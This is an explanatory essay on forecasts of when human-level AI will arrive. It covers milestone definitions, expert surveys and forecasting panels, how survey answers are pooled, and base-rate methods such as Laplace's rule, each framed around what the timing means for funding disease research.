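# When human-level AI will arrive, and whether disease research should come first

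## What is being forecast and why the date matters for medicine

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do most or all human work at least as well as people can. It is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Companies such as OpenAI are trying to build it. These companies, academics and professional forecasters have predicted arrival dates ranging from 2027 to well past 2100.

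That spread matters to medicine. An AI as good as the best biologists, running in thousands of copies, might find cures faster than today's laboratories. If such a system is five years off, a research programme that needs twenty may produce something AI has already found. If it is two centuries off, the people waiting for it will die before it arrives, and so will their grandchildren. Donors and people choosing careers have to decide between disease research and AI work without knowing how far off such a system is.

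### Four milestones

The philosopher Toby Ord lists "forecasting very different things while using the same words" among the common errors in AGI timelines (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, interview, July 2026). Most published forecasts give a date for one of four milestones, which differ in how much human work machines have to take over.

The easiest of these milestones covers a single profession. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as an AI that can fully automate AI research and development, including the "taste" for choosing which experiments to run. The group's follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), defines a lower milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Applied to research, the test is roughly whether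 a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR doesn't need to do physical work or know any medicine, but it matters to medicine because it might lead quickly to the other milestones. In the group's simulations, outcomes range from AI far surpassing human ability within months to progress fizzling out until more computing power is available.

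The next milestone is AI that can do all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this most precisely. In every primarily non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. Other forecasters use different thresholds. The AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) must match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with no limit on cost. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) covers only "most purely cognitive labor", but requires AI to beat humans on quality, speed and cost. A system three times as expensive as a person could therefore meet the institute's definition but not FutureSearch's.

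High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers all tasks, not just desk work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, notes that some older surveys used the same initials for machines that do most professions as well as a typical human, which is an easier standard to meet.

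The hardest milestone is full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues define it by occupations instead of tasks, as the point when engineers could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both of the survey's definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

Over one night shift, a hospital nurse writes up notes, checks doses, answers a worried relative on the phone, puts a cannula into a vein, turns a heavy patient to prevent bedsores and notices that another patient looks greyer than he did at midnight. A SAR need not be able to do any of this. An AI that does all non-physical work could handle the notes, the doses and the phone call, but its definition doesn't cover inserting the cannula or turning the patient. HLMI requires machines that can do those tasks too, and at a lower cost, so a robot that hits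 the vein more often than she does but costs the hospital twice as much doesn't qualify. Even if engineers met this standard with one machine for veins, another for lifting and a program for the notes, they might not have automated nursing, because the job includes dropping one task for another when an alarm sounds, and they would not have built anything that could run the ward until morning. On a strict reading, running the ward is itself a task, so HLMI would not have arrived either.

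Grace and colleagues take something close to the strict view. Machines that can do every task seem able to do every occupation, or nearly. Yet their respondents' median forecast was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, and the researchers do not know why the dates differ. Some people may have pictured robots when they thought about occupations and only software when they thought about tasks. Others may have grown more cautious after the questionnaire asked them about particular jobs, including surgeon. When respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics, then the sciences, then health care. These answers place both the people who find cures and the people who administer them among the last to be automated.

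The milestones do not always come in a neat order. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the definition of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which lags, but leaves out long projects and new scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. No one has the authority to announce that AGI has arrived, either. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that the company's Greg Brockman said AGI is here, but plenty of forecasters still put it years or decades away. Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see the cloud plainly from the valley and are right to prepare for it, even though they won't be able to say when they entered it.

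### Feasibility and adoption

All four milestones concern what machines can do, regardless of whether employers use them. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For narrower tasks, they defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year, should the lab choose to. Readers easily forget this distinction. Sarma and colleagues say the survey's full-automation estimate requires economic deployment, but the survey's wording rules out that reading. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their own respondents made the same mistake.

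The RAND study distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is used in ordinary products and workplaces, and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The length of the gaps between these stages is disputed. Productivity across American manufacturing took two to four decades to rise after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Uptake is also uneven. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, put use of AI above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

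Some forecasts leave out even the slowdowns that come before a capability exists. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Anyone estimating when something will actually happen has to add time for such slowdowns.

A molecule designed by an AI cannot cure anyone until people have tested it, approved it, manufactured it and delivered it to clinics.

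### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a probability distribution over the years in which a milestone might arrive. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the years by which that chance reaches 10% and 90%, which leaves a 20% chance that the milestone falls outside that range.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ines and Tomas, both give 2045 as their median year for HLMI. Ines's 10th-to-90th percentile range is 2040 to 2050, and Tomas's is 2028 to 2200. The table shows the chance each gives to HLMI having arrived, assuming Tomas spreads his probability evenly between each year he named and the next.

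| By | Ines | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | under 10% | 10% |
| 2040 | 10% | 38% |
| 2045 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 90% | 51% |
| 2100 | over 90% | 64% |

Suppose a laboratory asks both of them to fund work on Alzheimer's disease that should yield a treatment in 2040. Ines sees a 90% chance that the treatment will arrive before HLMI. She can fund it confidently, turn down a similar project that would finish in 2060 if she thinks HLMI would do the job as well, and use the 2030s to prepare for HLMI. Tomas can't plan this way because he sees more than one chance in three that HLMI will arrive before 2040, about an even chance that it still won't have arrived in 2050, and more than one chance in three that it won't have arrived in 2100. He wants some preparations finished by 2028, but he also wants young scientists to train for careers that may end before HLMI arrives. Reporting only that both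 experts "expect AI in 2045" would leave out these differences.

Real forecasts look more like Tomas's. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10th percentile of mid-2027 for automated coding, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085, so his range extends five years before the median and more than fifty after it. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that nearly everyone should hold a distribution of this shape because well-informed people disagree so widely. He advises hedging against an early arrival without giving up slow projects. A book, for instance, takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts roughly one chance in five on transformative AI (his term for AI that changes civilization) arriving within that time, so the book is still a reasonable bet. He thinks most plans should produce results before such AI arrives, because it is likely to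 disrupt any that take longer, and disease research is often slow to produce results.

Medians can also carry a condition that drops out in the retelling. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AI that does all non-physical work, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. But those figures assume that, at some point before 2100, most of the institute's panel will agree such AI exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%. So the chance by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%, and the year at which it reaches 50% falls in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since it multiplies medians from separate answers.)

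### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In April 2026 METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, published early results in which agents completed coding tasks of several weeks. In mathematics, AI has gone beyond what people had managed. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the field's most famous open problem. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page lists a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath,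 a test of advanced mathematics. AI is weaker at visual perception. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of this ability, 16% of the 2,876 items defeated all eight models on all three tries, before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on intuitive visual tasks and traced 53% of them to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. But models do well on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra judged which objects lay closer together, or further left, correctly 94% of the time, against 87% for people, who answered a different subset of the questions. Models can also be unreliable on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that models from several companies failed elementary tasks when they had to get them right every time. Progress is also slower on large, open-ended work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a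 new metric*, agents beat people on small, cheap jobs but fall behind as budgets grow and the tasks get harder. The night nurse's job depends heavily on close observation and on keeping track of long, messy work.

### Two kinds of AI work and two kinds of medical spending

Someone who asks whether medicine or AI should come first is asking several questions at once, because each word covers two activities.

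AI capability work makes AI more capable or brings human-level AI sooner, through better algorithms, larger training runs and faster chips. AI safety work makes advanced AI less likely to cause catastrophe, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities or finding ways to keep models under human control. The two overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, but the people who build these systems do distinguish them. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research to reduce AI's risks deserved higher priority.

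Disease research looks for new ways to prevent or treat illness. Delivery gets existing treatments, such as measles vaccine and tuberculosis drugs, to people who lack them, and equips clinics with basics such as working refrigerators. A vaccine given this year protects a child this year regardless of when human-level AI arrives, but a laboratory programme that starts this year may help nobody until the 2040s. If human-level AI arrives before then, the programme's results might no longer be needed.

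The date affects each comparison differently. Disease research and capability work both aim at treatments that do not exist yet, and either might produce them first. Money spent on delivering existing treatments can save lives now, whereas capability work may or may not bring cures sooner. Safety work gives patients a better chance of living to use the cures AI finds, though it finds none itself. It has to be done before dangerous systems exist, so an early date makes it more urgent. An early date also makes it more likely that AI will overtake a slow laboratory programme.

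## Surveys of AI researchers and panels of forecasters

In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. One was solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Todd writes that an AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that same month, the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

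All of the respondents to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* had published at top AI venues, and the paper's full title describes their expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Forecasts of human-level AI from earlier rounds of the same survey are among the most quoted in the field. The value of those forecasts depends a good deal on how AI Impacts words its questions and combines the answers.

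### From a researcher's answer to a headline year

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round was the largest, with 2,778 respondents. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team wrote that year to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could find contact details for who had published at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in one journal (JMLR). Earlier rounds drew on only two venues. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to accept. The team also paid respondents.

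To fit in more questions, the team put most of them to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so no one saw the whole questionnaire. The team also asked about dates in two ways. It asked half the respondents in how many years a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was to be feasible within 10 years, within 20, and within 40 or 50.

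*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzes the raw answers from 2023. The table gives the median answer to each question, for HLMI (every task) and for full automation of labor (every occupation).

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
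| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

A researcher with a settled forecast would give matching answers to both kinds of question, since both describe points on one curve. But the two halves of the sample gave median forecasts for an even chance of HLMI that differed by 20 years because of the wording. Respondents who got fixed probabilities gave a median of 20 years away. Those who got fixed years gave a median probability of only 30% at 20 years, reaching 50% at 40 years. The wording also affected forecasts for ordinary jobs. For retail sales, the median respondent who got fixed years gave 50% by 2043, while about 85% of those who got fixed probabilities expected an even chance by that year or earlier.

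AI Impacts has always found effects like this, and it keeps both wordings so that readers can see them. Averaging the two keeps the result from depending on one wording. But the average doesn't show which half of the sample was closer to what researchers really think, or whether most of them had thought about the matter enough to have a view that the wording could distort.

To get a single forecast for the group, the survey's analysts first turn each person's three answers into a smooth curve that rises from 0% towards 100% over the years. They take the curve from a standard family, the gamma distributions. Then they average the curves year by year. If F₁(t) is the chance that the first respondent's curve gives to arrival by year t, and there are n respondents, the pooled chance is

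P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

and the headline year is the one in which P(t) reaches 50%. Averaging years instead of probabilities would give nonsense. Some respondents wrote such enormous numbers that the mean answer for an even chance of full automation was about 784,000 years.

The curve-fitting has a flaw that affects individual forecasts more than the group result. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. The analysts chose the curve with the smallest squared error, which treats fitting 99% to a stated 90% as no worse than fitting 59% to a stated 50%. Adamczewski found that when a curve fitted badly, it tended to match two points and miss the third. One respondent put a 90% chance on a milestone within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98%, turning real doubt into near-certainty.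 When he instead used curves flexible enough to pass through every point, the group's totals barely changed.

### Why the same researchers say both 2047 and 2116

The survey's headline years for a 50% chance have changed over time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 estimates, which were 45 years away for HLMI and about 120 years away for full automation.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
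|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI hardly changed, while the date for full automation moved nearly three decades later. Over the next year, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full automation date 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which probably explains much of the shift. The sample also widened from two venues to six, though AI Impacts reports that this made little difference to answers about extinction risk. An HLMI date that shifted this much in a year may well shift again, and the 2024 round's subtitle suggests that it did.

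The gap between the columns is odder than the changes within them. A writer can cite the same survey to say that experts expect human-level AI within a few decades (2047) or in about a century (2116). Adamczewski found that other writers quote the HLMI figure, 2047, far more often. Readers who see only that figure will think experts expect human-level AI decades earlier than the survey as a whole supports.

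Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks the two dates make little sense together. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people by the late 2040s, those tasks include AI research. For both dates to be right, machines would have to spend two human generations doing the research that improves machines and still be unable to take over every job. He suspects that respondents were choosing not to think very hard about what such a world would be like.

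Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, because the team assigned the questions at random and the two dates come largely from different people. But this makes the problem worse for anyone using the numbers. Two random groups from the same pool should give similar answers to similar questions, so the gap has to come from the questions. The two questions had different definitions and instructions and came after different questions, but Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for the gap.

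Pooling then widens the gap between HLMI and full automation to 69 years, from 50 years between the fixed-probability medians in the raw answers. When Adamczewski plotted the chances that respondents gave to full automation by 2080 and by 2100, he found two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. Averaging such answers gives a middling probability that matches few respondents' views. The average passes 50% around 2116, but hardly anyone may put the chance at 50% by that year. The HLMI answers were also spread out but didn't split into two clusters, which is some reason to trust the earlier HLMI date more as a summary of opinion.

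### A single estimate from both questions

Adamczewski proposes treating the two questions as attempts to measure the same thing and merging the answers. He also uses the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the mean. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. For 2100 they say 0%, 5%, 90%, 100% and 100%, so the mean is 59% and the median is 90%. A forecast built from medians therefore starts later and rises faster, because the median is the middle answer regardless of how far away the others are.

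| Method, applied to the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's figure of 2110 for the occupations question is slightly earlier than the 2116 in the published paper.)

For the funder weighing an Alzheimer's treatment due in 2040, the chance that human-level AI arrives before the treatment is between 20% and 50% by the HLMI row, but under 20% by the merged row. Both rows come from the same answers, so the difference doesn't reflect any new information about AI.

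Adamczewski is moderately confident that merging the questions, as in the merged row, is an improvement, but he has "very low" confidence in his choice of the median, even though that choice changes the numbers a lot. He chose the median for a practical reason, that it gives the same result whether one pools probabilities or years. The argument for the mean is that a quarter of well-informed people might think something nearly certain while the rest think it nearly impossible. Someone planning for the future perhaps shouldn't ignore that quarter, as the median does.

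More usefully, he recommends that people stop quoting a single year. They could instead say that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103, and then show how much researchers' answers differ. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Experts in 2023 had no consensus date that better statistics could recover.

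### Who answers, and what they know

The most common complaint about the survey is that only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. If the other 85% think differently, the results reflect only a minority's views. Grace replies that this rate is normal for a survey of this size. In an analysis of 199 surveys, the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect around 10%. A similar recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

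This shows that AI Impacts did as well as could be expected, but it doesn't show that non-respondents agree with respondents. Grace has some evidence on that. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and the average question was answered by 96% of those who saw it, so few people quit when the subject turned to catastrophe. Grace knows of a few researchers who refused because they dislike the survey. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people make up perhaps 10% of non-respondents, but she thinks that figure is too high.

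The survey's dates could be too early if people worried about AI were more likely to respond. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, and their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence against the charge that activists produced the survey's findings on risk. It is weaker evidence that they didn't skew the dates, because the check concerned the extinction question and someone can expect AI early without being alarmed by it.

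Her team found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and that they expected HLMI earlier. A sample that included them in proportion to their numbers would have produced a somewhat earlier date. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the researchers contacted.

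The objection about expertise is harder to answer, because publishing a paper on image recognition doesn't make anyone good at predicting what the whole field will do in 30 years. Most respondents get little practice at forecasting and never find out how accurate they were. Grace largely accepts this, writing that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for more careful study. But she argues that policy has to rest on some guess about the future, and that a large number of relatively well-informed guesses is often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She adds that the survey can correct false beliefs about researchers themselves, such as the once common claim that nobody working in AI worries about extinction.

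The survey is most useful for showing how common a belief is among researchers. In 2023, it showed that neither arrival by 2035 nor arrival after 2100 was a fringe view, so a medical charity that ruled out either would be disagreeing with a sizeable share of the field. The survey doesn't show whether the field is right, and the two-decade effect of question wording suggests that many researchers are making up a number on the spot.

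The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked researchers whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would lead to AGI, and 76% of the 475 respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely (AAAI, 2025). The poll accompanied a report that 24 experienced researchers worked on between summer 2024 and spring 2025. It is good evidence that many in the field doubted the strategy of the largest AI companies. The question did not cover when AGI would arrive, though the poll is often cited as evidence for late dates. A researcher who expected some new idea to produce AGI in 2029 would have given the same answer as one who expected no AGI before 2150.

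It also isn't clear what counted as a current approach. When people first spoke of scaling, they mostly meant training larger models on more text. Todd lists three other sources of recent progress: reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers; giving models more computing time per question; and software that lets them act as agents. All three existed in some form when AAAI ran its poll. Respondents who doubted only that larger models alone would be enough could therefore have given the same answer as those who doubted that all these methods combined would be.

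### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Another way to deal with the weaknesses of one-off surveys is to survey a fixed panel every month and include people with proven forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project aims to map what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public believe about AI, and why. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments.

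The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in the results can't come from a change in who replied. In mid-2025 it asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute asked again in Wave 8, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals changed their answer by less than one level. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

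Wave 8 also covered AGI, meaning AI that can do all non-physical work. The median expert's date for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives and is recognized before 2100, which that expert considers 80% likely. Multiplying the probabilities that rest on this assumption by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast.

| By | If most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
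| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% at about 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, but their conditional median was 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by that year. Their earlier date is perhaps surprising, since one might expect AI specialists to be more excited about AI. The superforecasters also expected faster progress on coding. Their median date for an AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

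The panel seems to think that coding is one of the easier steps toward AGI. Experts expect AI to do reliable day-long software work in 2030 and AGI, if it comes at all, to arrive about 20 years later. The superforecasters' gap is 19 years. The definition of AGI helps explain the gap, because AI has to reach the standard in every mostly non-physical occupation, and falling short in just one would delay the date. AI could be doing most of the world's programming and much of its drug design before it met the panel's conditions for AGI, and that earlier stage might matter more for medicine.

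The answers about importance also weakly suggest that some experts think AI could change civilization without passing this test. Experts gave a combined chance of about 35% to AI ranking at level 9 or 10 by 2040, alongside agriculture or the rise of humans, but only about 20% to AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians.

The experts' date of about 2057 also seems late compared with the AI researchers' 2047, since LEAP's AGI excludes the physical tasks that HLMI includes, and an easier milestone should come sooner. Part of the explanation may be that AI Impacts pools its answers by the mean, which gives confident early forecasts more weight than a median would. LEAP's panel also includes economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI. And LEAP's question requires the agreement of other people, which HLMI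 does not.

### Forecasting what other forecasters will say

In Wave 8, LEAP asked for the chance that more than half of its panelists will agree, in a vote before 2100, that AGI exists. LEAP lets the panel decide because nobody has the authority to announce that AGI has arrived.

This caused trouble in the institute's first report. One question described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of rapid progress, and asked panelists to predict, for each, what share of the panel would later say it had matched reality most closely. The institute at first presented the answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. It changed the wording after a critic who writes as titotal objected, as comments under *Introducing LEAP* show. Under the corrected wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

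An invented example shows why the correction mattered. Suppose Maya is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panelists to be enthusiasts who will call it rapid regardless, so she answers 23%. Daniel thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will, so the share he expects on average is also 23%. They give the same answer even though Maya thinks the rapid scenario is almost impossible and Daniel gives it a 23% chance.

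The Wave 8 question avoids this confusion because forecasters give the probability of a majority, not the size of the vote. Maya would now answer close to 0% and Daniel 23%. The answers still combine uncertainty about whether AI will be able to do the work with uncertainty about whether panelists will admit it. If people keep raising their standards as AI meets them, the vote will come years after the ability, or not at all. The 20% chance of no agreement by 2100 includes both the possibility that AGI doesn't exist by then and the possibility that it does but the panel still disagrees. LEAP's dates are therefore probably somewhat late as estimates of when AI might start to find cures, though nobody knows by how much.

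The institute's summary gives two different standards for AGI. The main text sets the bar at a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote defines AGI as the first commercial system to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The footnote's standard is much harder to meet in fields where the best person is far ahead of the 90th percentile. If some panelists had that standard in mind, the dates are later than they would have been under the easier one.

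Even good forecasters don't always give such questions much time. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, calls his first forecasts "rushed". In early 2025 he hadn't known whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress was faster than he predicted on several questions, and most of the panel had predicted even slower progress. Many panelists may also have chosen numbers between the two trends, and if they did, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

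### How much depends on who is asked

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees came from places such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Berkeley and Princeton. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that AI might come to improve itself but disagreed about when. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that self-improvement would lead to explosive growth.

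Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how large that difference is across the field. The gap between company staff and the public is larger. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, while 5% of American workers thought the same about theirs.

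Some of that last difference must come from the jobs themselves. Much of the work at an AI company is programming, which AI already does well, while many American workers lift, drive, cook or care for people. But on the question about a Nobel-level discovery, both groups were judging the same event, and the gap was still 52 percentage points.

The gap has two obvious explanations. Anthropic's staff use the company's models all day and can see unreleased ones, so they may know more. But people who expect little from AI seldom join an AI company, and those who join spend their days among colleagues who share their expectations. If inside knowledge explains the gap, a medical funder should move towards the staff's view and worry about projects that won't produce results until the 2040s. If the gap comes from who applies for the jobs, the funder should move much less. The percentages would look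 the same in either case, so choosing between the explanations requires evidence about AI itself.

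## Estimates from base rates and from comparison with the brain

Some forecasts avoid the problem of whom to believe by using almost no evidence about AI. Suppose someone knows only that researchers began trying to build human-level AI in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and that they still hadn't succeeded by the end of 2026. OpenAI's Greg Brockman would dispute that they hadn't succeeded. From these two facts, this person can estimate the probability of success by 2040, and people who know more about AI can use that estimate as a starting point.

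### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if the only evidence is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The answer is (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

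For AI, the record consists entirely of failures. After T failed years, the chance of failing again next year is (T + 1) ÷ (T + 2), the chance of failing the year after that is (T + 2) ÷ (T + 3), and so on. Multiplying these fractions cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, so

P(no success in the next n years) = (T + 1) ÷ (T + n + 1)

Counting from 1956 to 2026 makes T equal to 70.

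| Chance that AI has arrived | Years from 2026 | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 2034 |
| 25% | 24 | 2050 |
| 50% | 71 | 2097 |
| 75% | 213 | 2239 |
| 90% | 639 | 2665 |

This table supports both "a one in four chance within 25 years" and "probably not before the 2090s". The wait for an even chance is always one year longer than the wait so far. The wait for a 90% chance is nine times that. This long tail comes entirely from uncertainty about the yearly chance, since 70 failures are compatible with one in a hundred but also with one in several thousand.

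For the funder whose Alzheimer's treatment is due in 2040, the rule gives a 16% chance that human-level AI comes first.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that Laplace's rule gives probabilities of AGI that are much too high. Applied in 1956, the rule would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. Changing the trial length from one year to one month raises the ten-year probability to 99%, and changing it to two years lowers it to 83%.

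The choice between months and years hardly matters after 70 years of failure, since it moves the even-chance date by about a year. The early optimism still matters, however, because under Laplace's rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived so far. In 1956, most people would also have doubted success within a year because ambitious research projects seldom succeed that quickly.

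Davidson therefore keeps Laplace's structure but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. They are the start date, the unit that counts as one trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and a setting for how quickly failures should lower that chance. Davidson usually leaves the last one at Laplace's value. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is then

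1 ÷ (N + n)

Laplace's rule sets N at 2, so the yearly chance of success starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/72 after 70 years of failure. A starting chance of 1/300 would fall only to 1/370. The same record of failure therefore greatly lowers the estimates of people who expected quick success but barely changes those of people who expected the project to take centuries. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence that it won't arrive soon. In his framework, anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have believed from the outset that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

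The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input and is the hardest to estimate. Davidson estimates it from groups of comparable achievements. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached, which took a median of 75 years, and then adjusts for having picked only successes. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that he puts the yearly chance of AGI below 1/130 on that comparison. Mathematicians solve about one in 170 of the notable open conjectures each year. He has the best data for this comparison but thinks it is the least relevant. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, and describes all the arguments for it as "fairly weak".

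The table applies his formula to the 70 years up to 2026.

| First-trial probability | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2034 | 2050 | 2097 |
| 1/100 | 2045 | 2082 | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 2067 | 2149 | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 2145 | 2382 | 3095 |

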